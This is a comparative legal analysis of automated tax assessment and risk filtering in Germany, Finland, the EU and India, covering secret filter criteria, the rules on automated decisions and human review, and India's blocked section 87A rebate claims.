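In 2024, eight years after Parliament passed the act, officials still handled about five out of six German income tax returns. Paper returns account for only a small part of that share. Taxpayers filed 81.1% of income tax returns electronically that year, and software decided 16.7% of all returns without an official. Even if all the automated cases were electronic, roughly 64 in every 100 returns arrived electronically and still went to an official.

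Frequent changes in tax law are another cause. The member of Berlin's parliament asked which laws since 2016 had given the tax offices more manual work, and the finance department listed more than twenty. They include tax relief for energy-saving renovations, new depreciation rules for residential buildings and changes to the tax treatment of homes let below market rent. Some affect only a few returns, and some created extra work only until the software was updated. The department does not measure how much any single law lowers the automation rate.

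New laws also slow automation indirectly. The German states develop their tax software together in a programme called KONSENS, and its programmers have to update the existing software whenever the rules change. Berlin's finance department says this work takes resources that could otherwise go into automating more cases. In 2024, maintenance took about 26% of the KONSENS budget of €312 million, almost as much as the 29% for regular development.

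The rate may also make the system look less automated than it is. A return counts as handled by staff whether an official spends one minute checking a single expense or an hour on the whole return, so the five in six returns that reach an official have not all had a full human review. Thuringia's ministry says the filter is meant to concentrate staff time on cases that matter for tax. A quick check on one point fits that aim, but it offers little help to a taxpayer whose problem lies in another part of the return.

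The published rates do not show whether each return went to an official because of the risk filter, the random draw, an official's own choice or a note from the taxpayer. Without that breakdown, nobody outside the administration can tell how often taxpayers use the free-text field or how many of their notes change an assessment. In its answer, Berlin mentions a software module for analysing its automation rate under the risk filter. The city has not yet put the module into use because it lacks the staff and has given other tasks priority.

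Tax offices are short of staff across Germany. In 2024 they had the equivalent of about 96,900 full-time employees, some 700 fewer than in 2022, and almost 6,900 posts were vacant. By the previous section's reasoning, this shortage makes the staff time spent on each referral more valuable, which gives an authority good reason to let software decide more cases. Whether it can do so safely depends on how many errors the risk filter misses.

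### Learned models and the pilot in North Rhine-Westphalia

*Einsatz von Risikomanagement-Systemen im Vollzug des Steuerrechts*, Neumann's 2016 expert opinion for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, compares self-learning filters with filters built on a theory of what makes a return risky. § 88(5) allows "automated systems" without specifying which kind.

This has caused some confusion about what German tax offices use. The University of Antwerp states that Germany has used machine-learning algorithms for fully automated tax assessment since 2017. The Baden-Württemberg politicians asked their questions because they understood the state's finance minister to have said that AI systems were already processing 18% of income tax returns. The ministry replied in January 2026 that the 18% was the automation rate and involved no AI. It said its tax offices used AI for research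 and for summarising or translating public information. For Baden-Württemberg, the ministry is the better source because it runs the system. Its answer shows that a return can go through fully automated assessment without a machine-learning model, though it does not establish what every other state does.

North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, went further in May 2025, when it began piloting an AI module in four tax offices. The national automation rates end with 2024, so they do not cover the pilot. Even a clear rise in the four offices' automation rates would be weak evidence that the module works, because an authority can always raise its rate by checking less.

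A better test would have officials fully review a random sample of the returns the module had cleared, mixed with other returns so that the officials did not know which were which. The state could then compare the errors found in that sample with those found in returns the ordinary filter had cleared. The tax offices should have a basis for this comparison because § 88(5) already requires random selection for full review.

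The choice of training data would matter too. A model that learns from officials' past decisions also learns to miss the errors they missed. If officials usually accept claims for a home office without asking questions, the model would rate these claims as low-risk, whether or not they are. Only returns that someone has examined thoroughly can correct this, which is another use for the random sample.

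The free-text field has the same legal effect under any kind of filter. If the graphic designer uses it to explain her deduction, § 155(4) treats the note as a reason for an official to handle the case, even if a model rates her return as very low risk.

### The dispute over secret criteria

The authorities must not publish details of the filters if this could endanger the consistent and lawful assessment of taxes. § 88(3) has a similar rule for internal instructions on how thoroughly to investigate particular groups of cases. Another provision, in the English text headed *Fifth Chapter. Limited liability of public officials*, covers people who ask about their own data. A tax office can refuse them information that would allow conclusions about the design of the risk filter and so seriously hinder the discovery of facts relevant to tax.

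Keeping a risk filter's thresholds secret makes it harder for taxpayers to invent claims that fall just below them. Suppose, as an invented example, that the filter in Baden-Württemberg ignored claims for work equipment below €300. If taxpayers knew this, some who had bought nothing would claim €290. If this happened in a tenth of the state's 4.69 million cases, they would deduct about €136 million in invented expenses. At a tax rate of 30%, the state would lose roughly €41 million a year, which honest taxpayers would in effect cover. An authority could deter some of this through random checks, but it would need far more of them than it does while the threshold is secret.

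The main objection is that these criteria decide how the law works in practice. Lutter and Kreth (2015), two tax judges who commented on the draft for the German judges' associations, objected that combining secret instructions, secret filters and decisions by software alone moved too many of the legislature's tasks and powers to the executive. A filter that never flags a certain deduction comes close to granting it to anyone who claims it, and Parliament has not voted on that. The services union ver.di also pointed out that the new § 88 allowed unpublished instructions on which cases to check.

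Schmidt (2021), in *Automatic Data (Further) Processing by the German Tax Administration*, notes that earlier law allowed the federal finance ministry to set risk parameters by ordinance. A draft existed in 2011, but the ministry never used the power. An ordinance would have been more open because it would have put at least the general approach into a public legal text, but any threshold it contained would have raised the problem of evasion.

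Other critics were more concerned with the individual case. Brandt, who gave evidence in 2016 for the German Fiscal Court Congress, argued that the rule of law requires the authority to establish the facts so that the state receives exactly what it is owed. He objected on constitutional grounds to general rules that limit this investigation without regard to the particular case. Neumann's requirements for a risk filter included traceability, transparency and a way to challenge the result.

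Secrecy probably does less harm to a taxpayer whom the filter stops than these objections suggest. An official examines her return, and if the official refuses a deduction, she can dispute the refusal without knowing why the computer selected her. Secrecy matters more if the filter keeps selecting people like her for no good reason, because she cannot detect that pattern from one assessment. The code does require tax offices to disclose the basis for some automated selections. They may use an automated random draw to order some taxpayers with advisers to file early, and under § 149(4) the order must say that the selection was random.

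The harm is greater for people who have paid too much but whose returns pass the filter. § 88(1) requires attention to facts in the taxpayer's favour, so a filter could also look for signs of an overlooked deduction. Under § 89, the authorities are even supposed to prompt taxpayers to correct a return that is clearly wrong because of an error or lack of knowledge. But *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* describes the filters' aim as detecting risky cases to prevent evasion. If the filters look only for underpayments, a nurse who forgets to claim her moving costs gets a quick assessment and loses the money. While the criteria are secret, neither she nor a court can easily find out whether the filters look for mistakes like hers.

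Both sides have a point, but much of the conflict concerns thresholds, and the authorities could publish a good deal without revealing any. They could report how often officials change a return that the filter has stopped, and how many of the errors they find in the random sample favour the state and how many favour the taxpayer. An evader could not use these totals to work out what to claim. Heinzten argues that the constitution requires an evaluation of the system and enough staff to do the remaining work. § 88(5) requires regular checks on the filters but does not oblige the authorities to publish the results.

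Objections could provide some outside evidence in the meantime. Thuringia's tax offices received 101,755 objections in 2025, including almost 15,500 connected with a property tax reform. The ministry reports how many it settled, but does not separate objections to automated assessments from objections to those handled by an official. Separating them would show whether taxpayers dispute the software's decisions more often than officials' decisions, without revealing how the filter chooses its cases.

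## Which cases the law reserves for a person: Finland and the European Union

In Germany, a taxpayer can bring an official into an automated assessment by writing a note on the return. Finnish law instead allows software to decide a matter if nothing in it calls for individual judgment, or if an official has already made that judgment. Parliament adopted this rule in February 2023, more than three years after the Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman had found the tax administration's automated assessments unlawful.

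### The ruling of 2019

Finland's Parliamentary Ombudsman checks whether public authorities obey the law. In November 2019, Deputy Ombudsman Maija Sakslin issued decision EOAK/3379/2018 on how the Finnish Tax Administration handled taxes that people and firms report on their own initiative, such as value added tax. If a return contained an error or a gap, software sent a letter asking for an explanation. If the problem remained, the software could issue an assessment without anyone reading the file. In *Lagbundenhetskravet vid automatiserat beslutsfattande i myndighetsverksamhet enligt finsk rätt*, the legal scholar Suksi describes two cases that Sakslin examined.

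One taxpayer's file contained a contradiction about the type of tax. The software sent several requests for an explanation, but the contradiction remained. It then issued an assessment with a 20% surcharge and a charge for late payment, although the taxpayer had already paid the tax. The authority withdrew the charge only after a claim for rectification, the Finnish procedure for asking an authority to reconsider its decision. An official comparing the payment with the return might have caught the mistake earlier.

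In the other case, the software sent 11,000 farmers and other primary producers groundless letters threatening them with estimated assessments and surcharges. According to the Tax Administration, none of them had to pay anything as a result. Sakslin was still concerned that if nobody examines the replies properly, a taxpayer can answer the letter in full and still get an automated assessment with a surcharge.

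She also found it unclear how taxpayers could get expert help or learn the reasons for a decision. They had only a general telephone number, and the staff who answered it had taken no part in deciding their cases. In another decision that year, EOAK/2898/2018, she criticised an automated decision because it did not show whether the authority had considered the taxpayer's arguments.

But the main problem was the legal basis. Finland's constitution requires an Act of Parliament for any exercise of public power, guarantees good administration, and makes officials accountable for their actions. Suksi explains that the automation provisions in tax law covered how the authority investigated cases but did not authorize software to decide them. Sakslin therefore held the procedure unlawful and called for precise legislation, including rules on which cases to automate and on public access to the algorithms.

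Each year the Tax Administration sent about 300,000 reminders about missing returns and issued just over 112,000 estimated assessments, with no person involved at any stage. If a taxpayer did not reply, the default was an estimate plus a 25% surcharge, so someone whom the software estimated to owe €4,000 would be billed €5,000.

The automation continued after the ruling. The 2023 law gave systems already in use another 18 months, until November 2024, to meet its requirements on remedies and notice. That deadline was almost five years after Sakslin's decision.

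### What the law of 2023 allows

*Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2023) added the new rules as chapter 8b of the Administrative Procedure Act, which applies to public authorities generally. The rules cover any case that software concludes without a person checking and approving the decision.

Section 53e permits this if no circumstances in the matter require case-by-case discretion, or if an official has assessed those that do. The software must then follow rules that people have drawn up in advance from the applicable law.

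Officials at the ministries of justice and finance explained the test at a briefing before the law took effect. *Julkisen hallinnon automaattisen päätöksenteon lainsäädäntö* (Vainio and Helin, 2023) lists examples of case-by-case discretion, including assessing someone's personal situation, weighing a case as a whole, and evaluating additional information in an application. The last example could partly serve the same purpose as the German free-text field, because a person would have to handle at least the part of the matter where an explanation needs evaluating.

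Vainio and Helin add that in practice the test excludes AI that learns, because nobody wrote its patterns down as rules beforehand. Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, likewise says it does not use learning AI to make automated decisions.

Under a companion chapter in the law on public information management, the authority must describe its decision rules in ordinary language, including the procedure for investigating the facts and hearing the person concerned. Someone must approve this description and answer for its lawfulness. Before switching the system on, the authority must adopt a deployment decision that sets out the legal grounds, and publish it online. For at least five years after a case, the authority must be able to show which rules it applied and where a person took part.

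This partly addresses Sakslin's concern about accountability. Officials used to answer for each decision they made, but now the person who approves the rules answers for thousands of decisions at once.

### A fixed allowance, a hardship claim and a mixed case

In an invented example, the law grants an allowance of €500 for each child registered at the taxpayer's address. A father claims it for two children, and the population register shows both living with him. The software can grant €1,000 because the law fixes the amount and requires no judgment. If the register shows only one child at his address, but he explains that the other lives with him every second week, a person has to evaluate his explanation. The software may stop processing the claim when it finds the mismatch, but it should not decide whether alternate weeks count.

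A hardship claim requires an official's judgment from the start. Suppose the law lets the authority reduce a tax bill when paying it would be unreasonable, and a carpenter applies because an illness has cut his income. An official has to consider his illness, his savings, his family's needs and perhaps how soon he can work again. The authority cannot replace that assessment with a programmed rule that refuses anyone with savings above €5,000. Software could apply such a limit if Parliament had set it, but if the limit is only the office's usual practice, the program would be replacing a judgment that the law requires.

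The mixed case falls under the second half of the test. The carpenter owes €2,400. An official reads his application, decides that the authority should waive half the bill, and enters that finding. The software then calculates the remaining €1,200, divides it into instalments and issues the decision without sending it back to her. Under chapter 8b this is still an automated decision, so the carpenter must get the notice and remedy that go with one. But an official has considered everything that needed judgment, which a signature on a finished draft would not guarantee.

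This division of labour works only if the official can record what she found. If her screen offers only "illness" or "unemployment" but the carpenter's problem is that he has to support a brother abroad, she needs to be able to take over the whole decision. The rules should also stop the software if the facts change after her assessment. Finland's Legal Register Centre (Oikeusrekisterikeskus) already has a similar fallback and refers a matter to a human if the conditions for automation are not met, according to its *Automated decision-making*.

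The test does not help the woman taxed on her former husband's interest, because nothing in her file shows the circumstance that needs judgment. The software would decide her case, and she would have to rely on the remedy in chapter 8b.

### The right to have a person reconsider

Under section 53f, an authority may use an automated decision against a natural person only if that person can claim rectification of every part of it, free of charge. The authority that made the decision, or one that shares responsibility for the same data, handles the claim. Section 53e forbids the use of software to decide the claim. The rectification requirement does not apply if the automated decision grants what the person asked for and nobody else's interests are at stake.

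Section 53g requires the decision to state that it was automated and where to find the deployment decision. It no longer has to name a person who can give more information, although the lack of someone to talk to was one of the complaints in 2019. The published deployment decision gives a contact for questions about the automated procedure, but that contact may not be able to help with questions about one's own case. Parliament's Administration Committee also wanted authorities to tell people from the start that software might decide their case, and how to get the case to a human. If the carpenter reads this before he files, he may be able to prevent a mistake instead of correcting it later.

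A draft tax bill of 2022 would have let software impose late fees and surcharges and grant rectification claims. In her response to the draft, *Lausunto* (Eduskunnan oikeusasiamies, 2022), Sakslin accepted that granting a claim does not endanger anyone's rights. But she warned that automating the rectification stage could leave a taxpayer with no right to have a human handle the case at any point. She also objected that the wording on penalties was loose enough to cover cases that needed discretion, and that the authority would not hear every taxpayer before charging a late fee.

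The draft's economic argument was that officials could not handle so many cases on time. It estimated that without the proposed automation, the Tax Administration would permanently need 872 more person-years of work. Sakslin pointed out that the need varied greatly between types of decision. Having officials handle refusals of requests for more time to file, payment arrangements and suspension of collection would take about two person-years and cost roughly €120,000, so a shortage of staff is a weak reason to leave officials out of those decisions.

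The draft of chapter 8b banned automated penalties, but the enacted text forbids automation only for rectification claims. A penalty can therefore be automated only if it passes the general test for discretion. Finnish Customs is more cautious and does not use automated decisions for sanctions. It also sends staff some cases that software could decide, chosen by risk criteria and at random, to check quality.

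### Article 22 of the GDPR

Finland needed the remedy in section 53f partly because of EU law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. A tax assessment has legal effects. But the regulation protects only natural persons, so a company cannot use Article 22 to challenge its assessment.

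The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises them and sets suitable safeguards. Tax authorities use the third exception, since consent means little when nobody may refuse to pay the tax. The regulation's introductory recitals mention monitoring and preventing tax evasion as purposes such a law may cover. Chapter 8b and the German provision on automated assessment are both authorisations of this kind.

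For decisions based on contract or consent, Article 22 guarantees the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision, but for decisions authorised by law it requires only "suitable measures" as safeguards. The recitals list the same rights for decisions authorised by law, along with an explanation of the decision, but recitals help to interpret EU law and do not create duties on their own. The EU's Court of Justice largely removed this difference in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 by interpreting the safeguards that national law must provide as including human intervention and the rights to express a view and challenge the decision.

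In 2022, Finland's data protection ombudsman had doubted whether rectification was enough, because software has already processed a person's data by the time that person can ask for a human. Sakslin thought the doubt was justified. But people can contest a decision only after it has been made. A later review can protect the carpenter reasonably well if an official considers his case afresh and he does not have to pay the disputed sum in the meantime. It protects him much less if he has to borrow money while he waits.

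### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after obtaining information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held and how it had arrived at her score. It described its method only in general terms, because it regarded the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it had merely supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision.

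In case C-634/21, the Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the person would not be fully protected. The lender would not know how the score was produced, and the agency, which did know, would not have to explain it to her under the rules on automated decisions.

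The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. Up to half of the member states had previously read it differently, and under their reading a taxpayer might have had to object before the article protected her.

Whether a tax risk score would qualify as an automated decision depends on what the authority does with it. Suppose a model gives the nurse's claim for moving costs a score of 90 out of 100, and an official then reads the nurse's receipts and decides the tax from them. This is probably not an automated decision about the nurse's tax, because the score only influenced which file the official opened. One could still argue that selecting the file is itself a decision, because an audit can be long and costly. A single request for receipts hardly seems to affect the nurse as much as a refused loan would, but a year-long audit might affect a self-employed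 person that much.

The argument for applying Article 22 is stronger if a score above 80 automatically holds back a refund. The taxpayer loses the use of her money before anyone has looked at her return, and if the refund is €3,000 and her rent is due, the effect on her is significant. The argument is also strong if officials refuse nearly every claim with a high score and look at little else. This second case is closest to SCHUFA, although there the credit agency and the lender were separate organisations. In a tax office, the same authority holds the score and makes the decision, so the gap that worried the Court is smaller. But a decision can draw strongly on a score whether or not the score comes from another organisation.

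If officials confirm 97 of 100 refusals that the model suggests, they may be following its score, or the model may be good at finding bad claims. To find out which, the authority could hide the score from some officials and see whether they still refuse the same claims.

Even if a score counts as an automated decision, the authority may use it when the law authorises this and provides the safeguards. Vainio and Helin explain that chapter 8b governs only the final decision and does not limit automation that assists officials or handles other stages of a case. An authority could therefore use a learned model to choose which returns staff examine, but could not let the model decide those cases. If such a score counted as an automated decision under SCHUFA, the authority would need a legal basis for it outside chapter 8b.

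### The AI Act and tax authorities

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to risk. It bans some uses and imposes the heaviest duties on those it classes as high-risk. Many automated tax decisions fall outside the Act, because its definition of AI covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and a recital excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. The program that grants the father's €1,000 is therefore not an AI system under the Act, but a risk filter trained on past audits generally would be.

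Annex III of the Act, which lists the high-risk uses, has no entry for assessing tax or selecting returns for audit. The closest entry is law enforcement, which includes profiling people to detect or investigate criminal offences. Recital 59 states that systems specifically intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk under that heading.

Interpretations differ on how much this recital excludes. On a broad reading, it keeps the ordinary work of tax offices out of the high-risk class. On a narrower reading, it removes only one ground for classifying a tax office's system as high-risk, and another could still apply. For example, Annex III separately covers systems that public authorities use to decide whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. A tax authority that pays child benefit could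 be subject to that entry when it uses AI to check a family's claim, but not when it uses AI to check the same family's tax return.

Critics also doubt that administrative tax work can be separated from criminal enforcement. A model may flag a return for a routine check that later turns into a fraud investigation. A penalty that national law calls administrative can also count as criminal under human rights law, as the European Court of Human Rights held in *Jussila v. Finland* (2006) about a tax surcharge of only 10%. The label "administrative" is therefore a poor guide to how much protection a taxpayer needs, although the ruling does not make every surcharge a matter of law enforcement under the AI Act, which has its own definitions. The phrase "specifically intended" may also exclude a system built to serve both tax auditors and criminal investigators.

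For now the dispute has little practical effect on the duties for high-risk systems, because they don't yet apply to the uses in Annex III. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. The GDPR already applies to personal data in tax systems, regardless of how the AI Act classifies those systems.

### The nominal reviewer

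Article 22 applies only to decisions made "solely" by software, so an authority could try to avoid it by having the software draft each decision and an official approve it. An official who approved 400 drafts in a working day of seven and a half hours would have a little over a minute for each. The rule would not apply if this counted as human decision-making.

In Finland, the taxpayer could even lose protection as a result. When a decision is openly automated, the authority must tell her that software decided her case, and it must publish its deployment decision. Chapter 8b imposes neither duty if an official has checked and approved the draft. PRH, the Finnish Patent and Registration Office, says that preparing a draft by software for the officer in charge is not automated decision-making under the Act. That may well be right if the officer examines the draft properly, but PRH's description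 would also cover an officer who does not.

One reply is that a token approval does not count. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in their 2018 joint guidelines that human oversight must be meaningful and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in a case about drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that their involvement had been much more than symbolic. Chapter 8b applies unless a person "checks and approves" the decision, so a decision that an official approves without checking is arguably still automated.

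SCHUFA provides another reply, based on how much the software's output influences the decision. A case stays within Article 22 if the reviewer draws strongly on a score, even if she has full authority. But the Court did not specify how strong the influence must be. A test that is too loose could cover an official who uses a program to multiply the carpenter's income by the tax rate, although she is right to rely on it completely. A workable test would be whether the official made up her own mind on the points that were open to judgment.

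Both replies depend on evidence that the taxpayer rarely has. She sees a name on a letter and cannot know whether its owner spent an hour on her file or a few seconds. The GDPR helps somewhat, because it makes the authority responsible for showing that it complies. To do so, the authority could record what the reviewer had in front of her, how long she spent, and how often reviewers change a draft. None of these measures is conclusive, since a good draft needs few changes. (How reviewers behave in practice is a separate question, which the Dutch childcare benefit cases and several experiments address.)

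The AI Act avoids part of the problem by requiring human oversight of high-risk systems whether or not a person signs the final decision. The people who oversee such a system must be able to override it, and its design must help them stay aware of automation bias. But if recital 59 keeps a tax authority's risk model out of the high-risk class, these duties do not apply to it.

Legislators could also give taxpayers the same right to notice and to a fresh look by an official whenever software drafted the decision, whether or not an official signed it. An authority could then not avoid those duties by adding a reviewer. Staff would have more claims to handle, including some against decisions that an official had already examined with care.

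## India: filing software that refused a claim

On 5 July 2024, less than four weeks before the main filing deadline, India's tax authority changed its official filing software so that some people could no longer claim a tax rebate. The Finnish and EU rules on automated decisions would have been little help to them, because the software did not accept the figure and nobody had issued a decision. In January 2025 the Bombay High Court ordered the authority to let people make the claim again, without deciding whether the claim was right.

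### The rebate and the two readings of it

The rebate comes from section 87A of the Income-tax Act 1961. The dispute began with assessment year 2024-25, which covers income earned in the year to March 2024. A resident individual under the default tax rules, whose total income was no more than Rs 700,000, could deduct a rebate equal to her whole income tax, up to Rs 25,000 (less than €300). But the Act taxes some income at special rates, such as 15% on short-term profits from shares. The two sides disagreed about whether the rebate also covered tax charged at these rates.

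Suppose a shop assistant had a taxable salary of Rs 400,000 and made Rs 100,000 on shares. Her tax was Rs 5,000 on the salary and Rs 15,000 on the shares. She owed nothing if the rebate covered both, but Rs 15,000 if it covered only tax at the ordinary rates.

The authority relied on the opening words of the rebate clause, which refer to income chargeable under the section that sets the default rates. That section is subject to the sections on special rates, so the authority concluded that income taxed under those sections did not count for the rebate. Taxpayers answered that the Act has only one "total income", and that it expressly denies the rebate for one type of long-term profit on shares, which would be unnecessary if the rebate never applied to special rates. Oddly, the authority's reading would also let someone with Rs 100 million in short-term profits get the full rebate on other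 income of Rs 700,000.

### What the software change did

The interim order in the Bombay High Court's *Public Interest Litigation (L) No.32465 of 2024* (2024) describes the change, which affected two return forms. The authority said that its software had lacked proper checks before July and that it had corrected an anomaly. Taxpayers had to file online, so they could not write the claim on a paper form. They also had to declare that the return was correct and complete, even if they believed it overstated their tax.

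The Chamber of Tax Consultants, a society with more than 3,800 members, and three taxpayers went to court. In December 2024 the judges ordered the authority to extend the deadline for late returns from 31 December to at least 15 January 2025, so that eligible people could claim the rebate. According to the Chamber's lawyers, the software accepted the claim again that January.

The authority also argued that nobody needed to claim the rebate, because eligibility depended on a person's income and not on what she entered. But its computers applied its own reading of the law instead of granting the rebate to everyone who might be entitled to it, so the shop assistant would still have been charged Rs 15,000. In its final judgment, *Public Interest Litigation (L) No.32465 of 2024* (2025), the Bombay High Court concluded that taxpayers did have to claim the rebate, and that if they didn't, the authority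 might later argue that it could not allow it. India's Supreme Court had already held that a taxpayer cannot add a new claim by letter and has to file a revised return. The shop assistant would have had to file that return with the same software.

### Whether a claim is right, and whether anyone can make it

Each side argued for four hours about what section 87A meant. The judges found the question "highly debatable" and left it to tax officials and the appeal bodies. They ruled only on whether the authority could stop people from making the claim.

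Their reasoning began with self-assessment, which both India and Canada use. Since the authority checks the figures only afterwards, a taxpayer has to be able to file the return as she understands the law, even if she is mistaken. India's constitution also allows the state to collect tax only by authority of law. If a form makes someone pay more than the Act requires and gives her no way to contest it, the state is collecting money without that authority.

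The judges also distinguished designing a form, which is an administrative task, from deciding a disputed claim, which officials may do when they assess a return, with a right of appeal. The Act let the authority set the format of electronic returns, but the judges did not think this allowed it to enforce its own view of a contested provision. They compared the block to a court clerk refusing to accept a lawsuit because he thinks it will fail.

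An earlier case involving the company Lupin shows how a block can exclude a valid claim. The electronic form did not let Lupin claim a deduction based on a Supreme Court decision. After the High Court allowed a paper return, the authority accepted the claim.

Blocked claims are also hard to count. Once the shop assistant leaves out the rebate, her return matches the authority's calculation, so there is no discrepancy for a filter to catch. She gets no notice refusing the rebate, and the authority can count her return as one that software handled without difficulty. She also had no free-text field like the one German taxpayers can use to explain why they disagree with the tax office.

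### The argument for blocking claims at entry

The authority's best argument was that more than 85 million people file online and officials examine only a small share of the returns in detail, so a wrong claim that gets past the software may never be caught. The government's lawyer argued that the form matched the Act, that nobody has an enforceable right to make a claim that may be wrong, and that the system could not process returns based on each person's own beliefs. A block can also spare taxpayers trouble. If the authority will refuse the rebate anyway, the shop assistant may prefer to find out while filing rather than get a bill with interest a year later.

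The judges answered that the Act already provides for wrong claims. Software processes every return and can remove claims that the law expressly bars, while interest, penalties and prosecution discourage people from making them. Officials examine few returns of any kind, so the lack of examination could not justify blocking one contested claim. The prediction that the system would collapse was also weak, because the software had accepted the rebate before 5 July and accepted it again in January.

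Blocking is much easier to justify when there is no real dispute. Software should stop a taxpayer who enters a date of birth in the future, and the United States rejects some electronic returns at filing because identity details don't match. For a contested claim, the software could accept the figure but warn the taxpayer that the authority disagrees and may charge interest. This would give her the same useful information as a block while still letting her claim.

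The judges ordered the authority to change the software immediately, for assessment year 2024-25 and later years. They refused a broader order that filing software must never restrict a claim, because they had no concrete case showing what such an order would do. They also declined to suspend the notices already issued to refuse the rebate, and told the taxpayers who had received them to use the ordinary remedies.

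### Refusals after the judgment

People could now enter the claim, but the authority kept refusing it when processing their returns. The Central Board of Direct Taxes' *Order under section 119 of the Income-tax Act, 1961* (2025), issued that September, repeated the authority's reading of the law. Outlook Money notes that many early filers had claimed the rebate before the July change. Taxmann's *CBDT Waives Interest on Sec. 87A Rebate Demands* explains that the authority withdrew rebates it had already granted and billed the taxpayers, but waived the interest on late payment for those who paid by 31 December 2025.

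Taxpayers now had a refusal they could appeal. Financial Express' *IT Department denied 87A rebate on short-term gains* describes one case, in which the processing centre refused Madhu Agarwal a rebate on tax from short-term profits. The official who heard her first appeal decided for her and held that a mechanical adjustment could not settle a debatable point of law. In August 2026 the Jaipur bench of the Income Tax Appellate Tribunal (ITAT) upheld her claim. The tax authority could not cite a contrary ruling from the Supreme Court or the High Court with jurisdiction over the case.

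Other benches reached the same result for the following year. Mint's *Tax rebate on short-term gains under dispute* reports that the Nagpur bench allowed a rebate of Rs 23,494. Mint's *Section 87A rebate on STCG* reports that in Delhi, the tribunal restored Renu Singla's full rebate of Rs 25,000, which the processing centre had cut to Rs 3,500. One ITAT order followed the Ahmedabad bench, which had relied on the Bombay judgment, although the High Court had not decided who was right about the rebate.

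First appeals were less predictable. In a case reposted by Tax Heal, the processing centre reduced a rebate from Rs 25,000 to Rs 12,066, and the appeal official dismissed the taxpayer's challenge, relying on the authority's September circular. The reported cases also come from taxpayers who pursued appeals. The Chamber had warned that few would do so for Rs 25,000 or less, and nobody knows how many paid instead.

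The Finance Act 2025 expressly restricts the rebate on income taxed at special rates from assessment year 2026-27. The tribunals applied the restriction only from that year, and the Jaipur and Nagpur benches found that the change supported the taxpayers' reading of the earlier law. So the shop assistant probably had a good claim for the year the software blocked it, but the same claim would fail now.

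### Notice before an automatic adjustment

A taxpayer is better protected when software changes a return she has already filed. Under section 143(1)(a) of the 1961 Act, the processing centre can correct arithmetic errors and remove claims that are clearly wrong based on the information in the return. It must first tell her, on paper or electronically, what it proposes to change. The centre must consider any reply, and it makes the change if she does not respond within 30 days.

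Suppose the shop assistant's return shows a deduction of Rs 50,000 in one place and Rs 5,000 in another. The centre proposes to allow only Rs 5,000, and she can explain which figure is right. If she misses the message and doesn't reply, the centre allows only the lower figure. But she has stated her claim, and she can still appeal.

How much the notice helps depends on who reads the reply. The section requires the authority to consider the reply but does not expressly require a person to do so. The Chamber's lawyers complained that replies to proposed adjustments met "the same fate" as the original claims, although they gave no figures. A gap in the notice rule may also have affected the rebate cases. The rule covers changes to a person's income, but the rebate is deducted from her tax, so the authority could argue that it did not have to warn her before refusing the rebate.

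A related rule protects taxpayers when the authority corrects a return it has already processed. Mint's *ITAT Surat ruling* describes a retired employee named Patel, who had received Rs 802,000 for unused leave and claimed that all of it was exempt from tax. His employer had listed only Rs 300,000 as exempt. The authority first paid his refund, then added about Rs 502,000 to his taxable income in November 2021 without giving him notice or a chance to respond. Almost five years later, the tribunal set the correction aside because the authority had not heard him. It did not find that the whole sum was exempt, and it acknowledged that the ceiling for the period was Rs 300,000, so his claim may well have been wrong.

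### Faceless assessment and the right to a hearing

Officials examine some returns in detail, usually through a procedure called faceless assessment. Under section 144B, a national centre assigns the case to a unit of officials whom the taxpayer does not know and who may work in another part of the country. All messages go through the centre. An official still decides the case, but the taxpayer cannot visit or phone that person.

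Anonymity makes it harder to bribe an official or to benefit from knowing one. The Bombay judges welcomed it for similar reasons, writing that technology reduces arbitrariness in the choice of cases. But an official who reads only uploaded documents may miss something that a short conversation would reveal. Before the unit increases the tax, it has to send a notice, which the taxpayer can answer in writing. She can also ask for a video hearing, but she has to know that this is possible.

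In *Sanjay Aggarwal v. National Faceless Assessment Centre* (2021), the centre issued a taxpayer's assessment without the hearing he had requested. At that time the Act provided only that a taxpayer "may" request a hearing and that a senior official "may" approve it. The Delhi High Court held that, despite this wording, the centre still had a duty to consider the request. It set the assessment aside and let the centre decide again after hearing him.

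Parliament rewrote the section in 2022, and officials must now allow a hearing when a taxpayer asks for one. The same amendment removed a clause that had made an assessment void if the authority didn't follow the faceless procedure. A taxpayer who is refused a hearing can still ask a court to set the assessment aside, but can no longer rely on that clause.

A separate dispute is about the power of local officers, who work outside the faceless system, to reopen past assessments. The Punjab and Haryana High Court struck down a retrospective provision on this power (Business Standard, *Centre moves Supreme Court over striking down of Income Tax Section 147A*, 2026). In September 2026, the Supreme Court suspended that ruling and listed the case for 3 December (Business Standard, *SC stays P&H High Court ruling striking down Section 147A*, 2026). The disputed assessments are on hold until the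 Supreme Court decides.

The Income-tax Act 2025 replaced the 1961 Act from 1 April 2026. Section 270 keeps the notice before automatic adjustments, and section 273 keeps faceless assessment, with a hearing on request. The old Act still governs returns for income earned before that date. King Stubb & Kasiva's *Direct Tax Newsletter* (2026) cites the old Act when giving the filing deadlines for assessment year 2026-27. Most taxpayers will file their first return under the new Act in 2027.

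## Assessments drafted by the tax office: South Africa, Canada and Hesse

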